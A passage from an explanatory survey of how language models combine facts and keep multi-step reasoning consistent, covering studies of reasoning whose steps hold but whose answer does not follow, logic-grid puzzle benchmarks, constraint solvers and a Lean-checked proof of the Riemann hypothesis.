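Accuracy stayed at chance, 2%, on questions that needed a table entry missing from every training example. Because the tables were random, no learner could have worked out a missing entry, so this result is not evidence for or against chaining. Wang and colleagues' experiment with separate facts is a better test, because the network had learned each fact and still could not use them together.

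Chang and colleagues' coverage principle describes networks that neither learn a property of the relation, such as "left undoes right" in Detkov and Thomson's worlds, nor reuse the same operation at different steps, as the looped networks do. Chang and colleagues do not claim that coverage limits networks that do either.

They also found that networks may represent a bridge in a form that does not resemble the token for its name. The usual method for reading a network's middle layers converts internal states into the nearest output tokens, so it can miss such a bridge. He and colleagues used this method to conclude that some of their networks did not use a bridge, which makes that conclusion less certain than the networks' failure with new facts.

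Training on written steps reduced the amount of data needed. It lowered the exponent for three-step chains from 2.58 to 1.76, and the exponent was then nearly the same for chains of two, three and five steps. Writing the bridge turns a long chain into a series of single lookups, so the network no longer has to learn from final answers alone which phrases are interchangeable.

Written steps help less when a question uses the same piece of information twice, like the year in "Who was mayor in 1980 of the city where Ann lived in 1980?" If Ann lived in Leeds in 1980 and Ben lived there in 1990, the same question about Ben and 1990 may have a different answer, because Leeds may have had a different mayor in each year. A network can therefore learn that Ann's city and Ben's city lead to the same answer only from questions about the same year. On an artificial version of this task, ordinary networks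 failed to generalise fully even after training on most of the possible combinations. One reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, but it had formed a separate representation of each bridge for each value of the repeated token. Networks that learned to write the bridge first did better, but they still made errors under training conditions that gave perfect scores on ordinary two-step chains.

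## Written reasoning whose steps hold but whose answer does not follow

A model that writes "John Lennon" before identifying his mother has split one hard question into two easy ones. It still has to choose relevant steps and then give the answer they support. Chu and colleagues studied responses in which every written step was correct, but either the steps were irrelevant or the answer did not follow from them.

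One of their questions asked which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*, and the prompt supplied the facts. Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, wrote that Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck* and was born in 1926, that Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give* and was born in 1960, and that Jewison was born before Holofcener. It then answered *Please Give*.

### Sound steps and sufficient reasoning

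Chu and colleagues call a response locally sound if the evidence or earlier steps support every step that makes a claim. They call it globally sufficient if its steps address the question asked (alignment) and would, if true, establish the model's answer (closure). Their "local-global gap" covers responses that are locally sound but not globally sufficient. It concerns whether an argument holds together, not the share of tokens that are right.

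The study started with 1,300 questions that require combining several facts, drawn from three public datasets, and kept the 866 whose evidence was enough to determine the answer. Each of the three models, which had 8 or 32 billion parameters, answered every question once, with extended thinking turned off in the two that offer it. Two people labelled each response, and a third resolved their disagreements.

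| | Globally sufficient | Not globally sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Every step sound | 1,914 | 145 |
| At least one unsound step | 371 | 168 |

Of the 313 responses that failed as a whole, 145 (46.3%) had no unsound step. This share overstates the problem because most responses had only sound steps. Only 7.0% of those responses failed as a whole, compared with 31% of responses with an unsound step. The gap accounts for 132 of the 484 wrong answers, or just over a quarter.

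The 371 responses in the opposite corner reason properly from a false premise or through a faulty step. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that coherent reasoning is associated with more right answers even when a step is wrong. Mathematics teachers labelled solutions to school problems, each containing at least one error. When every step addressed the problem and followed from the steps before it, 52% of the solutions reached the right answer, compared with 24% of the others. The comparison rests on about 50 solutions by older models.

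### Three ways to miss the answer

In 51 of the 145 gap responses, the steps addressed a different question from the one asked, for example by following the wrong person or dropping a condition. In 25, the steps addressed the right question but stopped before establishing its answer. In the other 69, as with *Moonstruck*, the steps established the correct answer but the model gave a different one.

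This last kind is the hardest to explain by missing knowledge or missing steps. The model may reach its answer partly by a route that bypasses its written steps, as GPT-3 may have done when it multiplied correctly after writing faulty steps. But Chu and colleagues labelled only the text, so their study cannot show how a model arrived at its answer.

Common tools for catching unsupported statements miss most of these failures because they score a response by the share of its claims that the evidence supports. All five of Qwen's steps about the two directors would pass, and the wrong film is at most one unsupported claim among six. The tools also make mistakes that lower the scores of reliable responses. On one tool, reliable responses averaged 0.92 and gap responses 0.83, too close to tell them apart in most cases.

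Chu and colleagues set each of three such tools to flag no more than 5% of reliable responses. The best one caught 11.0% of the gap responses and 40.8% of responses with an unsound step. They then tried two checks that ignore the evidence. Comparing the steps with the question caught two-thirds of the responses that had pursued the wrong target, and comparing the answer with the steps caught 56.5% of those whose answer contradicted their reasoning.

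Each of these two checks caught 62 of the 145 gap responses (about 43%) and wrongly flagged up to 95 reliable ones.

### Training a model to follow its own steps

Chu and colleagues propose a training method, E-Closure, that uses small edits to each example. Suppose the evidence is that Ada wrote a novel and was born in Paris, France, and the question is which country the novel's author was born in. One edited version changes her birthplace to Berlin, Germany, and changes the steps and answer to match. Another keeps the evidence and changes the question.

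The model learns to write the correct response to each version. It also has to prefer "France" to "Germany" after the original steps, and "Germany" to "France" after the edited ones. Similar pairs link the evidence to the first step that depends on it, and the question to the steps as a whole. For each comparison, the training procedure computes

shortfall = 0.5 − (log p(right output) − log p(swapped output)),

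with log-probabilities averaged over the tokens, and adds a penalty that grows with the shortfall once it is above zero. A model that always leans towards "France" cannot avoid the penalty, because the comparison runs in both directions.

On average across the three models and three collections, E-Closure raised the share of responses that were both sound and sufficient from about 70% to 89.0%, and accuracy from about 80% to 92.8%. But the gap rate also rose, from 5.4% to 6.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct responses roughly doubled the gap rate.

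Part of this increase arises because the gap rate counts only responses whose steps are all sound, so repairing a bad step can add a failed response to the count. On the hardest collection, E-Closure raised the share of Ministral's responses with only sound steps from 30.2% to 90.2%. The gap rate rose from 5.5% to 18.6%, while the share of responses that failed as a whole fell from 34.5% to 23.4%. A low gap rate can therefore mean that a model reasons well or that its steps are bad. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the trained models' responses, and people checked a sample.

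### Right labels and the wrong match

Models can also contradict judgments they make in separate answers. *GEB-Bench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pictures and stories that each express one of 25 abstract patterns, such as recursion or tiling. A story expresses its pattern through how it is told; a tiling story, for example, repeats one sentence template with different people and objects. In the main test, the model sees a picture and four stories and picks the story with the same pattern. In separate questions, it names the pattern of the picture and of each story by choosing from four labels.

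| Model | Questions with all five labels right | Correct matches on those questions | Correct matches on all 210 questions | Fixed rule using the model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 76.0% | 71.0% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.0% | 71.7% | 67.1% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.9% | 43.2% | 41.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 41.6% | 35.7% | 66.2% |

The fixed rule picks the story whose label matches the picture's. Using only each model's labels, it did better than that model's own choices. In one case, Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly labelled a picture of cubbyholes as tiling, and all four stories correctly, but then matched the picture with a story told by two alternating speakers.

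This resembles the compositionality gap, in which a model can answer both halves of a question but not the whole. However, the matching question doesn't list the patterns, so the model may compare the picture with the stories on some other basis. When Zhang and colleagues told the models which pattern the picture showed, GPT-5.5 scored 87.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 96.2%, so these two models could evidently match a given pattern to the right story.

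Many of the pictures are also ambiguous. GPT-6 Astra, acting as a reviewer, gave only the intended label to 39.0% of them and accepted several labels for another 45.2%. On the 31 questions where it judged the picture and all four stories unambiguous, GPT-5.5 matched 26 correctly and the rule matched 30. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model matched 25 and the rule 29. Some of the difference remains on these questions, but it is only four questions per model.

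### Logic puzzles scored by cell and by grid

Logic-grid puzzles make it easier to see whether a model's conclusions fit together, because each has exactly one solution. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, give an example with three houses in a row. Eric, Peter and Arnold live in them, each with a different drink (milk, water or tea) and a different hobby (photography, cooking or gardening). The clues are:

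- Arnold is not in the first house.
- Eric drinks milk.
- The photographer is not in the first house.
- The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
- Arnold drinks water.
- The milk drinker is not in the second house.

Eric cannot be in the second house, and he cannot be in the first because the cook lives to his left. He must be in the third, which puts the cook in the second. Arnold is not in the first house, so he must be in the second and is the cook. Peter therefore lives in the first house and drinks tea. Eric must then be the photographer, and Peter gardens. A model that puts Eric in the wrong house will get several other cells wrong too.

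The benchmark has 1,000 such puzzles, from two houses with two attributes to six houses with six.

| System | Whole puzzles right | Cells right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7% | 80.5% |
| o1 | 81.0% | 78.7% |
| o3-mini, high setting | 91.7% | 95.7% |
| Devstral Small 2 with a solver | 97.9% | 98.3% |

The first three rows come from Lin and colleagues. The other two come from *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) by Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, who took the o3-mini scores from the official leaderboard in June 2026.

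If o3-mini's errors had been independent, it would have solved only about half of the puzzles with 95.7% of cells right. It solved nearly all of them, so its errors must have been concentrated in a few. o1 scored higher on puzzles than on cells, which is possible because it failed mostly on the large puzzles, which have more cells. Reasoning models therefore tend to either solve a puzzle completely or get many of its cells wrong, so they show almost no local-global gap here.

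The models did worse on larger puzzles. o1 solved 97.2% of the smallest puzzles and 42.5% of the largest, while GPT-4o fell from 80.0% to 0.5%. Lin and colleagues attribute much of o1's advantage to its longer reasoning, which averaged around 5,000 tokens per puzzle against about 540 for GPT-4o.

o3-mini dates from January 2025, so the official leaderboard says little about the best models of late 2026. LLM Stats' *ZebraLogic Leaderboard*, which compiles scores from elsewhere, lists 97.3% for a version of Qwen3. The original puzzles are now close to solved.

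### Searching, voting and checking

Lin and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o did better with more attempts. Among 128 attempts at each puzzle, at least one was right for 69.1% of the puzzles. But taking the majority answer from 32 attempts raised the score only from 31.7% to 38.0%, and using all 128 did not raise it further. The model scored 33.0% when asked to look for mistakes in its own answer, and 32.1% when asked a second time.

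GPT-4o could thus often produce the right grid without being able to recognise it. A program could easily identify the right grid, since only one fits all the clues. But for the largest puzzles, 128 attempts per puzzle included the right grid just 7.0% of the time.

Checking each step, instead of only the finished solution, greatly reduces the computation a model needs to produce a correct answer. Suppose a model gets each step of a 100-step solution right 90% of the time. If a program checks only the finished solution, the model must write about 38,000 solutions on average to get a correct one. If the program checks each step and the model retries until the step passes, it needs about 111 attempts at single steps in total. Few problems allow this, because it requires a program that can tell whether a step is right.

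Another approach is to leave the combining to a constraint solver, a program that searches for a grid satisfying all the clues. The model only translates the clues for the solver. In *Logic.py* (2025), this raised a model's score on the ZebraLogic puzzles from 24.9% to 91.4%. Skaisgiris and colleagues built a similar system. Like *Logic.py*, it sends errors back to the model, which has to revise its translation if the solver finds no solution or more than one. Devstral Small 2, with 24 billion weights, got the 97.9% in the table with this system, though it did equally well on its first try, before any revision.

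Skaisgiris and colleagues also generated 400 larger puzzles, with up to eight houses and ten attributes. On every one, gpt-oss-20b reached its limit of about 30,000 tokens before giving an answer. With the solver and feedback, it got 84.75% right. They tested only models of up to 30 billion weights on these puzzles, so it is not known how the largest models would do without a solver.

These results show that small models can understand the clues one by one, but they provide little evidence about whether the models can combine them, since the solver does the combining. The solver also guarantees only that the grid satisfies the constraints it received. If the model mistranslates "directly left of" as "directly right of" and exactly one grid fits, the program returns that grid, although it is wrong. In Chu and colleagues' terms, the solver ensures closure but not alignment.

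### What the strongest models do without a checker

The best evidence about the strongest models comes from tasks that give no credit for partly correct outputs. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that this Anthropic model solved 97.5% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 90.4% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in July 2026. On these puzzles and in multiplying numbers of up to nine digits, written reasoning has closed most of the gap between getting the parts right and getting the whole output right.

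Scores are much lower on ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the fixed puzzles with interactive environments. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, the highest of any model at the time. An agent has to find out how each environment works as well as choose many actions in a row, so the low score does not show that consistency is the problem.

### A proof of 17 million lines

The longest consistent output that a model has helped to produce is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis places all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, on a single line. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026, having found it with the company's model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

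A model making independent mistakes would need to average fewer than one in about 25 million lines to have an even chance of writing a text of that length without errors. Lean makes such accuracy unnecessary because it rejects any step that does not follow, so the author can correct the step and try again.

The Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean community blog, 2026). Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs checked the underlying proof. Rubinstein ran all 175,187 files through Lean's core checker and found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

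The checking programs cover soundness and closure by confirming that each step follows and that the steps end in the stated theorem. They cannot check whether that theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. To establish that, the communities relied on a definition that experts had already vetted and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

The proof shows that a model working with a strict checker can keep an extremely long argument consistent. The checker can only reject steps, so the proof also depended on proposing millions of lines that fitted together, which a model without real mathematical ability could not have done.

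*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that the work took months of repeated guidance from an expert, so the result does not show what Claude could do alone. The finished code also has no record of how many steps Lean rejected, so it cannot be used to calculate Claude's error rate.

The written argument, without Lean, is still incomplete. Alpöge published no readable version, explaining that written drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI systems to write a guide to the proof. Its second draft, dated 22 November, has 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements that it does not fully prove. Two days is very little time for such a task, so the draft is weak evidence about what models can do.

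People also struggle to keep long proofs consistent. According to Torres, on the day of Alpöge's release another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a person and not checked in Lean. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.
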